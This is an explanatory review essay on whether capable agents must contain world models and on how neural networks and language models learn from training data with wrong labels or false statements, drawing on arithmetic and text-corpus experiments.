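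The agent also knows which shift has happened, just as the dispatcher hears the value of q. Richens and Everitt reply that this only strengthens their conclusion. An agent that copes without being told the shift would cope equally well if it were told, since it could ignore the information, so it must have the same knowledge. This is a good defence of the claim that robustness requires a model, but not of the claim that a model brings robustness, because they assume the shift is known when they calculate good policies from a model. A dispatcher with a perfect map who hasn't heard that the bridge is closed will go on sending cabs there, and real planning agents have often failed to adapt to changes in their environment.

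Finally, the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its score. A classifier meets this condition because labeling a photograph doesn't change it, but most robots and game players don't. Richens and Everitt thought the restriction was only a convenience, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their version covers, for example, an industrial robot that moves around and transforms the products it handles.

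### Many goals in one environment

Another line of work keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent observes exactly. It can get from any state to any other, and the action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The number n is the goal's depth. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is now a failure rate relative to the best agent. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

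|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses goals that make the agent commit to one of two outcomes with its first move. Suppose a left turn at an icy corner brings the cab to Main Street with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a skid down a side street. The agent can meet its goal either by going east first and then reaching Main Street on at most k of its next 50 left turns at that corner, or by going west first and then reaching it on more than k. When k is 40, a good agent starts west, because more than 40 successes are likely. When k is 48, it starts east. The switch comes at about k = 45, and dividing by the 50 turns gives 0.9, the probability of reaching Main Street.

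Each attempt takes up two subgoals, so depth n allows (n − 1)/2 attempts. The bound is the standard deviation of the success rate over that many attempts, divided by √(1 − δ). For the icy corner and a failure rate δ of 10 per cent, it is 0.045 at depth 101 and 0.022 at depth 401. Even an agent with a high failure rate has an accurate model if it keeps to that rate over long enough sequences of subgoals.

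Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violated their theorem's assumptions, training them on random experience in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, which makes the bound useless. But the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the goal depth at which the agents did well on average.

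The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the state that immediately follows its first action, even perfect choices give no information about the size of any transition probability. Such an agent needs no world model in this sense.

This theorem covers new goals but not distribution shift, because the environment never changes. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. If a state includes both the weather and the traffic, an agent can plan for any goal using only the probabilities of moving from one combined state to the next. Those probabilities generally aren't enough to determine whether, at a given moment, the weather influences the traffic or the traffic influences the weather.

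### Bets and average regret

Both theorems demand good performance in every case on a long list. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that regret is low on average over a set of test goals, and lets the agent choose at random. The either-or goals become bets on whether an action will lead to a given state at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. Suppose the better bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent puts probability w on the worse one. Its regret, as a share of the best possible chance of success, is

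w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

A wrong choice between nearly even bets costs almost nothing. When the better bet wins three times in four, m is 0.25, and a regret of 2 per cent means that the agent chooses the worse bet at most 3 per cent of the time. Nayebi estimates the transition probability from the share of thresholds k at which the agent bets on "more than k". If δ̄ is the average regret, the average error over all transitions is at most

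t/√n + δ̄/c + O(1/n), where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

The number γ, between 0 and ½, sets the boundary between close bets and clear ones, and the bound holds for any γ in this range. The first term comes from close bets, where low regret hardly constrains the agent. Their share of all thresholds shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The second term comes from clear bets, where every wrong choice noticeably raises the regret. This term doesn't shrink as goals get longer. The last term is a rounding error of order 1/n. With 400 attempts, an average regret of 0.02 and γ = 0.25, the first two terms are 0.087 and 0.030.

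This average can be misleading. In a city with 50 corners, the probabilities of reaching each corner after a given turn add up to 1, so they average 0.02. A model that gave every transition a probability of zero would have an average error of only 0.02, well below the bound of about 0.12. An agent that knew nothing about the streets and always bet on "at most k" would also have an average regret of about 0.02, because most turns never lead to most corners. Low average regret is therefore evidence of a model only when it is well below one divided by the number of states. For agents that can't see the whole state, Nayebi addresses the same problem by assuming that the tests include enough clear bets on each side.

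In that setting, the agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. A cab in fog may reach two corners that look identical, but going north leads to the station from one and to the river from the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two routes must make the same bet at both corners, so it bets badly at one of them. Nayebi derives from this a lower limit on regret, which rises as the tests include such pairs more often and as the right bets become clearer.

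An agent can bet well without knowing the exact odds. Nayebi constructs two environments with the same best bets but some different probabilities. For example, an event might have a 60 per cent chance in one and a 90 per cent chance in the other. To recover the probabilities, the investigator has to offer the agent choices between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known odds. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error in the estimated probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the agent's average regret on these choices.

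Even exact transition probabilities don't always determine what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose the bridge and the tunnel each make a cab late on half of all days. In one city, the same storms delay both routes, and in another, traffic always blocks exactly one of them. If a cab arrives late by the bridge, the tunnel would also have made it late in the first city but not in the second, even though each route has the same chance of delay in both cities. Nayebi proves that in general the recovered model can predict what an action will lead to, but not what a different action would have led to on the same occasion. The exception is an environment where each action has only one possible outcome in a given state.

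### How much of a model, and in what form

None of these theorems shows that the agent has an explicit world model. They show that an outsider can calculate one from the agent's choices. A large enough table listing the best decision for every announced shift would satisfy Richens and Everitt's condition, even though it performs no simulation. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Failing to recover a model also doesn't prove that the agent lacks one, because an agent might know its environment well but plan so badly that the knowledge can't be recovered from its choices.

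Another criticism, made by Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, is that the either-or sequences used as goals are unnatural. They instead ask what follows from success at a single ordinary goal, maximising a reward that depends on the state. If all possible transition probabilities are initially treated as equally likely, learning which policy is best provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For a city with 1,000 corners and four possible turns at each, this is 2,000 bits, while a complete model would need almost four million separate probabilities. Recording one turn for each corner also takes 2,000 bits, so a memorised list of turns contains all the information that the theorem guarantees. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form this information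 takes.

Richens and colleagues defended their choice of goals by arguing that the logic used to express them is a natural way to give instructions and that the proof needs only a small subset of them. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) reduced the requirement further. For agents that don't choose at random, it is enough to test goals with just two alternative sequences, and the error shrinks faster, as log n/n. Cifuentes also extended the original theorem to agents that do choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always achieves at least half the best chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

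Cifuentes found a more serious problem when he allowed agents that can't see the full state, because the theorem still holds for an agent that sees nothing. Since the goals have no deadline, a blind cab that turns at random will eventually make all the required attempts. Only its first move, which places the bet, depends on knowledge, so the agent has to know one probability and do some arithmetic, but it doesn't need to be able to find its way. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. It does fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, because a blind agent can then be optimal without knowing the world. Which transitions one could still recover in that case is an open question.

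Agents may also need a model of only part of their environment. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici, Richens and colleagues (2026) prove this for agents that are competent with a limited set of actions. The model recovered from such an agent covers those actions but may omit others. A cab's model, for example, could omit driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The result holds even if the agent fails badly on some tasks, as long as its failures on different tasks are independent. For example, if the agent's regret at depth 400 exceeds 0.1 on fewer than one task in ten, the probability that a given entry in the model is off by more than about 0.08 is below one in 10,000. In a simulated block-stacking task, a planner with a perfect simulator but a faulty list of feasible actions failed when it had little time to search.

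### Where corrupted data fit in

In all these theorems, regret is the gap in performance between a finished agent and the best possible one in the real environment, regardless of how the agent learned its policy. The theorems therefore don't apply to an agent that wrong labels have left with high regret, and they don't explain how an agent achieved low regret despite wrong labels.

Richens and Everitt's reconstruction also covers only variables that influence the utility. The clerk who mistyped last year's rides has no effect on whether today's cab arrives on time, so a dispatcher could satisfy their condition without representing the clerk. But if the dispatcher also relies on live traffic reports that the clerk types, the clerk's mistakes influence the decision and, through it, the utility. To keep regret low when the clerk becomes more or less careful, the dispatcher has to know how the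 reports depend on the real traffic, including how often they are wrong.

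## Random label errors in small networks that can learn an exact rule

Theorems about agents that already perform well do not settle whether a network can learn to perform well when many of its training labels are wrong. Researchers have studied this question most closely in small networks that learn arithmetic from data with random errors. They mainly measure test accuracy, the share of questions outside the training data that the network answers correctly. Some also measure the share of wrong training labels that the network does not reproduce.

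### Early findings, 2016 and 2017

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that ordinary image networks can memorise random labels. When they gave every photograph in the CIFAR-10 collection a random label, a version of the Inception network matched 100 per cent of its training labels, but its test accuracy was 9.8 per cent, about what guessing gives with ten classes. On ImageNet, a network matched 95 per cent of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. When only some labels were wrong, the networks memorised those too, and test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels.

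When the same Inception network was trained on the correct labels, it classified 86 per cent of new photographs correctly, even without the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle. A network that can fit any labels is not restricted to simple functions, so classical theory gives no reason to expect it to do well on new data.

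One possible answer is that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise exceptions. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) reached this conclusion in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, after training networks from 100 random starting points for a single pass through the data. On real images, the networks consistently got the same examples right, which suggests that they had found shared patterns. On random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), considers the evidence for this order sufficient. Its explanation is that wrongly labelled examples push a network's weights in inconsistent directions that partly cancel, while correct examples of the same class push them in similar directions.

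Networks can also learn from very noisy labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, and test accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. If the random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, the correct digit gets 11 labels out of 101 on average, against 10 for each wrong digit. The networks needed considerably more data to learn from such a small difference. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a more general result. When errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes and the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data increase. For ten classes the limit is 90 per cent.

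Image experiments can't easily show what a network has learned. Test photographs share textures and backgrounds with training photographs, so a high test score may come from a rule, from shortcuts, or from both.

### A rule with a known solution

Modular arithmetic avoids this problem. Adding two numbers modulo p means taking the remainder after dividing their sum by p. With p = 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113² = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest. A table of memorised answers would score about 1 per cent on the test. Each question also occurs only once, so if the label for 100 + 20 is wrong, the network can correct it only by using other sums.

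Researchers also know what a network's solution looks like. The networks in these experiments have one hidden layer of neurons between the input and the scores for each possible answer. Each hidden neuron k has one weight for every value of a, one for every value of b, and one for every possible answer c. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, give weights that solve the task, which are waves:

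uₖ(a) = cos(2πωₖa/p + αₖ)
vₖ(b) = cos(2πωₖb/p + βₖ)
wₖ(c) = cos(2πωₖc/p + αₖ + βₖ)

All three also have a common scale, omitted here. The frequency ωₖ is the number of full waves between 0 and p, and the phases αₖ and βₖ determine where the waves start. The neuron adds uₖ(a) and vₖ(b), squares the sum, and multiplies the result by wₖ(c). This is its contribution to the score of answer c. Squaring produces the product of uₖ(a) and vₖ(b), and a product of cosines contains a cosine of the combined angles. One part of the contribution is therefore proportional to

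cos(2πωₖ(a + b − c)/p).

The other parts still contain the phases, so they cancel when summed over many neurons with different phases. The part above equals 1 at every frequency if c is the right answer. If c is wrong, the cosines at different frequencies nearly cancel. With p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and their cosines sum to 56 for the right answer and −½ for every wrong one.

A neuron that stores individual answers has no need for such regularity, and its weights mix many frequencies. Doshi and colleagues measure the difference with the inverse participation ratio. If ŵⱼ is the strength of frequency j in a list of weights, the ratio is

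Σ|ŵⱼ|⁴ / (Σ|ŵⱼ|²)².

The ratio ranges from 1/p, when all frequencies are equally strong, to 1, when only one is present. Neurons with a high ratio contribute to the rule, while those with a low ratio memorise.

Networks often reach the wave solution late. They first match every training label while test accuracy stays near chance, and test accuracy jumps to nearly 100 per cent only after much more training. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

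### The rule and the wrong answers in one network

Doshi and colleagues trained networks of 500 hidden neurons on half of all sums modulo 97, after giving 35 per cent of the training sums random labels. A network trained without any technique to discourage memorisation matched nearly all of its training labels, including the wrong ones, and also answered nearly all unseen sums correctly. For a mislabelled sum, the network's scores peaked at both the true answer and the wrong label, with the higher peak at the wrong label.

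They then removed neurons one at a time. Removing those with the lowest participation ratios first made the network lose the wrong labels it had memorised, but it still answered unseen sums correctly. Removing those with the highest ratios first made it lose the rule but keep the wrong labels. The rule and the memorised errors were therefore in largely separate neurons. Both tests used the same trained network, so differences in data, size or training can't explain the result.

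Techniques that discourage memorisation led networks to fit fewer of the wrong labels. One such technique, weight decay, shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. With weight decay set to 5, the network memorised only some of the wrong labels. At 15, it first memorised every label, then grokked the rule, and finally gave the true answer for nearly all mislabelled sums. Its test accuracy was then 100 per cent, while its accuracy on the training labels was about 65 per cent because 35 per cent of them were wrong. At 20, it learned the rule but then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

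Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had much the same effect. The wave solution survives the loss of a few neurons because it has several at each frequency, but memorised answers do not survive such a loss. BatchNorm, which standardises each neuron's output and multiplies it by a learned factor, left the memorising neurons in place but gave them small factors.

These effects depended on the network's design. In transformers, switching off more than 10 per cent of neurons with dropout didn't help, and three-layer networks failed to fit their training data even with 5 per cent dropout. Rejecting wrong labels was also harder with cross-entropy (the average surprisal of the training labels), the usual training objective for classifiers. Only a narrow range of weight decay worked with that objective. On handwritten digits, weight decay still led networks to reject wrong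 labels, while dropout lowered accuracy on both training and test data.

### A rule that the output hides

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, made the task much harder. They trained two-layer networks with cross-entropy on half of all sums modulo 113, with up to 80 per cent of the labels wrong. At 80 per cent, the training set has about 1,280 correct labels and 5,100 wrong ones. The wrong labels were spread evenly over the 112 other answers, so a Bayesian learner that allowed for random errors would still find the rule easily. The neurons used ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

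The networks memorised the wrong labels and did badly on unseen sums, yet their weights contained the rule. Liu and Lu showed this by finding the strongest frequency in each neuron's answer weights wₖ and deleting all other frequencies from wₖ, uₖ and vₖ. The filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy, even when 80 per cent of the training labels were wrong. A network built from the deleted frequencies reproduced many of the wrong labels but did poorly on unseen sums.

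In another test, Liu and Lu kept the trained weights but replaced ReLU with squaring, or with a mirrored ReLU that responds only to negative values. Test accuracy stayed the same or rose, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell, so only the memorised answers depended on the exact shape of ReLU. Filtering also helped a transformer, though less. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its final layer raised test accuracy from 76.8 to 87.8 per cent and cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 100 to 36.8 per cent.

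A separate experiment found the same gap between weights and output. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks of 256 neurons on 30 per cent of all sums modulo 97, then replaced the learned weights with ideal waves, keeping only each neuron's frequency and phases. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over 15 runs.

| Wrong training labels | Trained network | Rebuilt from ideal waves |
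|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 92.7 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 55.2 | 99.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 98.5 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 95.8 |

Rebuilding a network of random weights in the same way gave about 1 per cent accuracy, which is chance, so the procedure does not produce the rule by itself. Swaroop also rebuilt networks as they were when they first matched 99 per cent of their training labels. The original networks' test accuracy was at most 0.1 per cent at that point, but the rebuilt networks reached 85 per cent with clean labels and 68 per cent with 30 per cent of labels wrong. Much of the rule was therefore present while the networks still appeared only to memorise, and grokking in these experiments strengthened a solution that had already begun to form.

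Both methods depend on knowing that the rule consists of waves. In Swaroop's tests with other neuron types, a network with tanh neurons answered 99.6 per cent of unseen sums correctly, but its rebuilt version scored 0.8 per cent because the original network's phases fit together slightly differently from how the method assumes. Failure to extract a rule is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks it.

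Liu and Lu tried to separate the rule from the errors without this knowledge. They ranked neurons by the largest contribution each could make to any answer, and used correctly labelled validation sums to decide how many to keep. This helped, especially when few labels were wrong, but far less than filtering frequencies. Filtering the selected neurons didn't close the gap either. Many neurons evidently carried parts of both the rule and the memorised errors. Doshi and colleagues had found a cleaner split under milder conditions, with squaring neurons, a different training objective and 35 per cent wrong labels.

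Test accuracy got worse as networks grew towards the size at which they could just fit every label, then improved as they grew further. Arpit and colleagues had suggested a reason in 2017, when they found that networks trained on noisy digits needed more neurons. Extra neurons may let a network store the exceptions without disturbing what it has learned from the rest of the data.

Liu and Lu also built part of the rule, a + b = b + a, into some networks by using the same weights for both numbers. These networks must give 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 the same answer, so they can't match random errors that give the two sums different labels. Their test accuracy still varied erratically with their size, and they did well only when strong weight decay made them disregard the wrong labels.

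### Wrong labels first

Liu and Lu also found that in the first steps of training, networks matched the wrong labels sooner than the correct ones. Arpit and colleagues reported the opposite order.

Their explanation starts from the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the training error fastest. Each step moves the weights against the sum of two gradients, g_c from the correctly labelled sums and g_w from the N_w wrongly labelled ones. For a small step, the progress per wrong label is proportional to

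g_w · (g_c + g_w) / N_w,

and the formula for correct labels has the same form. Early in training the two gradients partly conflict, but the step still reduces the error on both groups. When few labels are wrong, N_w is small, so the progress per wrong label can be larger. The effect was indeed strongest at low noise.

This formula does not explain why a smaller group's gradient isn't proportionally weaker. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which Liu and Lu co-wrote, offers an explanation. Early in training, two examples reinforce each other if they share a label and one of the two numbers. Two correct sums never do this, because 3 + b gives a different answer for each b. But if 3 + 60 is wrongly labelled 8, it shares both the 3 and the label with 3 + 5. With 10 per cent wrong labels and every possible sum in the data, a wrong example has about 2 such partners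 on average and a correct one about 0.2. The network therefore first learns accidental regularities, such as a slight excess of the label 8 among sums that start with 3. This account applies only to the start of training, when the weights are small.

The two findings may be compatible, because the tasks and training procedures differed. Photographs of cats resemble one another in simple ways from the start, while neither number in a modular sum gives any information about the answer by itself. Liu and Lu also used all the data in every training step, and they expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each batch contains different errors.

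They report the same order on handwritten digits, but those figures are unconvincing. After one step with 5 per cent wrong labels, the network matched 10.9 per cent of the wrong labels and 2.9 per cent of the correct ones. A network that is right on 2.9 per cent of images outputs one of the nine wrong digits on the other 97.1 per cent. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over those nine digits, it will match 97.1/9 = 10.8 per cent of them by chance, without memorising anything. On modular sums, a network would match less than 1 per cent of labels by chance, so chance can't produce the effect there.

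### Errors in the question instead of the answer

Corrupted inputs cause a different problem. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) generated random strings of zeros and ones and labelled each string using a function of a few of its bits. They then flipped each bit with a fixed probability, trained small transformers on the corrupted strings with the original labels, and tested whether the transformers gave the right answers for uncorrupted strings.

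Transformers succeeded on two well-known functions, parity (whether the number of ones among the chosen bits is odd) and majority (whether most of the chosen bits are ones). On majority with an odd number of bits, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs, an older type of network, even at modest rates of corruption. But transformers usually failed on 3,200 functions that Peters and colleagues picked at random. These transformers predicted the labels of new corrupted strings almost as well as is theoretically possible, but still gave wrong answers for clean strings.

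For example, suppose the label is 1 only if three particular bits of the original string are all ones, and each bit then has a 25 per cent chance of flipping. If those three bits are all ones in the corrupted string, the probability that they were all ones in the original is 0.75³, or 42 per cent. The best guess is therefore 0, and 0 is even more likely for any other corrupted string. Always answering 0 is wrong for 12.5 per cent of corrupted strings, while the true function is wrong for 14.5 per cent, so training that minimises errors on corrupted strings favours the constant answer. Parity and majority over an odd number of bits are exceptions, because for them the true function is also the best predictor from corrupted strings.

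The best predictor from corrupted strings is usually simpler than the true function. Peters and colleagues measure simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of bits in a string whose flipping would change the output. A random function of n bits has a sensitivity of about n/2. When n is large and each bit flips with probability p, they prove that the best predictor from corrupted strings has a sensitivity of about

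(n/π) arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) ).

With a fifth of the bits flipped, this is 0.34n. Earlier research found that transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity, which leads them further towards the wrong function.

To separate this tendency from the effect of the data, Peters and colleagues designed a function that outputs 1 if exactly three or four of eight bits are ones. When a fifth of the bits are flipped, 52 per cent of the strings that show two ones originally had three or four, so the best predictor also outputs 1 for strings with two ones. On corrupted strings, this predictor is right only about 0.4 percentage points more often than the true function, but its sensitivity is 2.6 instead of 3.5. The transformers moved towards the predictor's simpler function, while LSTMs memorised their training data. Transformers learned the true function when the training objective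 rewarded sensitivity, but only if the reward was about the right strength.

The reward did not help with a majority of four bits, where the true function predicts corrupted strings much worse than the best alternative does. A tendency towards simple functions therefore explains the failure when the data barely distinguish two functions, but in other cases the training objective favours the wrong function. The experiments used artificial functions, independent flips and fairly high rates of corruption. At rates below about 10 per cent, the true function was usually also the best predictor.

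Corrupted strings can still contain enough information to identify the true function. In the example with three bits, the label is 1 for 42 per cent of corrupted strings with three ones and 14 per cent of those with two. A learner that assumed a quarter of the bits were flipped could work out that the label is 1 only when the original string had three ones. A network can learn to predict labels from corrupted strings without making this inference, so success at that task is no evidence that it has learned the rule.

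Networks trained with some wrong labels could contain the rule and still give wrong answers. Someone who knows the form of the rule can extract it from such a network, but the network's own answers follow the rule only if it outweighs the memorised errors. Whether it did depended on weight decay, the size of the network and the share of wrong labels.

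## Random and consistent falsehoods in text used to train language models

Language models learn from text that contradicts itself. One web page may give the correct date of a battle and another a wrong one, and a model in training learns to predict both. Some errors are slips that rarely recur, while popular misconceptions appear in the same form on thousands of pages. An ideal Bayesian learner could easily discount the slips. But if a consistent error were as common as the truth, the learner could not tell from the text alone which was true. Researchers who want to compare language models with this ideal have to write the errors themselves, because nobody knows every error in real training text.

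### Every problem solved twice

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears with two step-by-step solutions in English, one correct and one wrong. The wrong solutions contain random errors in one version of the corpus, while in the other a single false rule produces the wrong solution to every problem of the same type. Krestnikov trained transformers of four sizes from scratch on each version. Both solutions have the same format and are equally common, so if a network gives the correct one more probability, frequency can't be the reason.

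The usual test compares the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer, which exaggerates any preference for the truth. Suppose half the answers to multiplication problems in the training text are wrong, each by a random whole number from 1 to 5 in either direction. For 7 × 8, the correct answer is 56 and there are ten possible wrong ones. A network that has learned only how often each kind of answer occurs gives 56 a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong number 5 per cent. If the test compares 56 with 58, the correct answer is ten times as likely. The same is true for every other problem, so the network passes the test every time, although it gives wrong answers a combined probability of 50 per cent. With 20 possible wrong answers, the correct answer would be twenty times as likely as each wrong one, but its probability would still be 50 per cent.

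Krestnikov's corrected measure adds up all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)).

In the example this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50 per cent. If a network instead memorised the one wrong answer the corpus contains for 7 × 8, it would give 50 per cent to 56 and 50 per cent to that answer, and the share would be the same. A share above 50 per cent is a preference for the correct answer.

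The table gives the results in per cent, averaged over four networks of each size.

| Parameters | Random errors: problems on which the correct solution beats the wrong one in the corpus | Random errors: share against that one wrong solution | Random errors: share against all possible wrong solutions | Consistent rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 65.5 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 76.0 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
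| 26 million | 89.2 | 80.3 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the probability, nine points above chance. The excess looks three to four times as large when measured against a single wrong solution. The smaller networks showed no preference for the truth. They gave the correct solution well below 50 per cent, partly because small networks give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training, which could hide a weak preference. On a related corpus with no wrong solutions, a network with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answer only 64.1 per cent of the probability, compared with 99.7 per cent at 86 million. On a second corpus, in which each text contains either a correct or a wrong solution, the preference appeared at 12 million parameters,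 and the correct solution's share reached 59.4 per cent at 86 million.

A learner that predicted the corpus perfectly would also score 50 per cent, even if it could distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, because half of them are wrong. The extra nine points therefore mean the largest network assigned correct solutions a higher probability than their frequency in the corpus. The preference didn't shrink when Krestnikov added more random errors. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, chance is 20 per cent, and the correct solution got 36.1 per cent.

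Random errors also reduce accuracy less than their share of the training data suggests if a network outputs only its most probable answer. The wrong answers split half of the probability among them, so the correct answer can be the most probable even if it gets no more probability than all the wrong ones combined. On 500 test problems, the largest networks trained with random errors solved 52.8 per cent, and those trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5 per cent.

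The networks never favoured the truth over these consistent rules. The share of problems on which they gave the true solution the higher probability fell slightly below 50 per cent, because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average and shorter texts are more probable. Among problems whose two solutions had the same length, the share was between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent. When 60 per cent of the solutions in the training text followed the false rule, networks gave the false solution the higher probability on 72 per cent of problems. When 80 per cent followed it, they did so on 90 per cent of problems. Comparing the probabilities of the two solutions is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong solution.

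The same happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and made a false copy of each by replacing names according to a fixed scheme, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Networks trained on equal numbers of true and false paragraphs gave the true version a higher probability in 46 to 49 per cent of new pairs.

### Errors that a network can predict

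Krestnikov originally attributed the preference for truth to compression. A network that predicts text well can be used to store it in fewer bits, since the bits needed for each word equal its surprisal. A false rule takes little space, while random errors need a separate entry for each problem. On this view, training should favour the truth more strongly when the errors take more information to describe.

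Two experiments seemed to confirm this until Krestnikov applied the corrected measure. In the first, each problem in the corpus used one of several false rules, picked at random. Going from one false rule to two raised the proportion of problems on which the correct answer beat a single wrong one from 47 to 79 per cent, but the corrected share stayed at 48 per cent. In the second, a false rule added an offset to a product, taken from a fixed table of 1 to 64 entries. At 86 million parameters, a longer table raised the correct answer's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent, but lowered its share against all possible wrong answers from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent. Networks that hadn't learned the table were spreading their probability over its entries. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference depends on how much there is to store.

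The table experiment also produced an exception to the finding on consistent rules. With a single entry, the false rule always adds the same number, so it is completely consistent, yet the correct answer got 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. Consistency alone evidently doesn't determine whether a network resists an error. Unlike the rules in the main experiment, this one corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference in results.

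A further experiment kept the list of possible wrong answers the same, about 17 or 18 per problem, and changed only the method of choosing among them. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the wrong answer, through a lookup table of ten offsets. Harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits. Another used the sum of all the numbers in the problem, which also determines the wrong answer exactly, but no network learned that rule. The table shows the results, in per cent, for networks with 474 million parameters on new problems.

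| What determines the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer against all possible wrong ones | Share against the chosen wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9 | – |
| All the numbers in the problem | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Three last digits | 48.8 | 91.6 |
| Two last digits | 49.2 | 88.6 |
| One last digit | 43.4 | 65.1 |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2 | – |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the networks couldn't predict the wrong one. The same contrast between wrong answers picked at random and those picked by the one-digit rule appeared in networks of up to 3.08 billion parameters. Even with the one-digit rule, however, the correct answer was more probable than the wrong answer the rule picked. The figures imply that the correct answer got about 43 per cent of the probability, the rule's wrong answer roughly a quarter, and the other wrong answers about a third.

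A share below 50 per cent could mean that the networks had moved towards the false rule or that they were less sure of the correct answer, and the saved results don't show which. The networks in different rows also trained on different problems, so some may have become better at arithmetic than others. Krestnikov varied the errors and the size of the networks but did not examine the networks' internal representations, so the experiments don't show whether a better model of arithmetic would have helped.

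### Learning which sources to trust

Krestnikov's networks had no information about who had written each solution. Real text often contains clues about its source, and a model that learned to use them could discount even a consistent error. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model already trained on ordinary text.

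In one study, researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training data contained definitions linking each string to a person, and questions and answers that used the string in place of the name (for example, that xyz was a queen). Because the strings were new, the definitions didn't contradict anything the model already knew, unlike the false facts that other researchers have implanted in trained models. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings: a reliable tag for definitions that always agreed with the answers, or an unreliable tag for definitions that never did.

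In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new strings, some with each tag, but on no questions about them. When they then asked about the people behind the new strings, the model more often answered as if the definition were true when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions with different strings and tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from later examples.

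The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared in other language models, in a small transformer trained from scratch on a number task, and in an image network. The model ignored tags that were right half the time but relied too much on tags that were right 95 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it learned false definitions with the reliable tag more readily than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted both tags. A model could therefore accept the occasional errors of a source that is nearly always accurate.

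One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable one. It may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag, but this wouldn't explain why it did better with the new tag, and the researchers have no explanation. When they combined both stages of training into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

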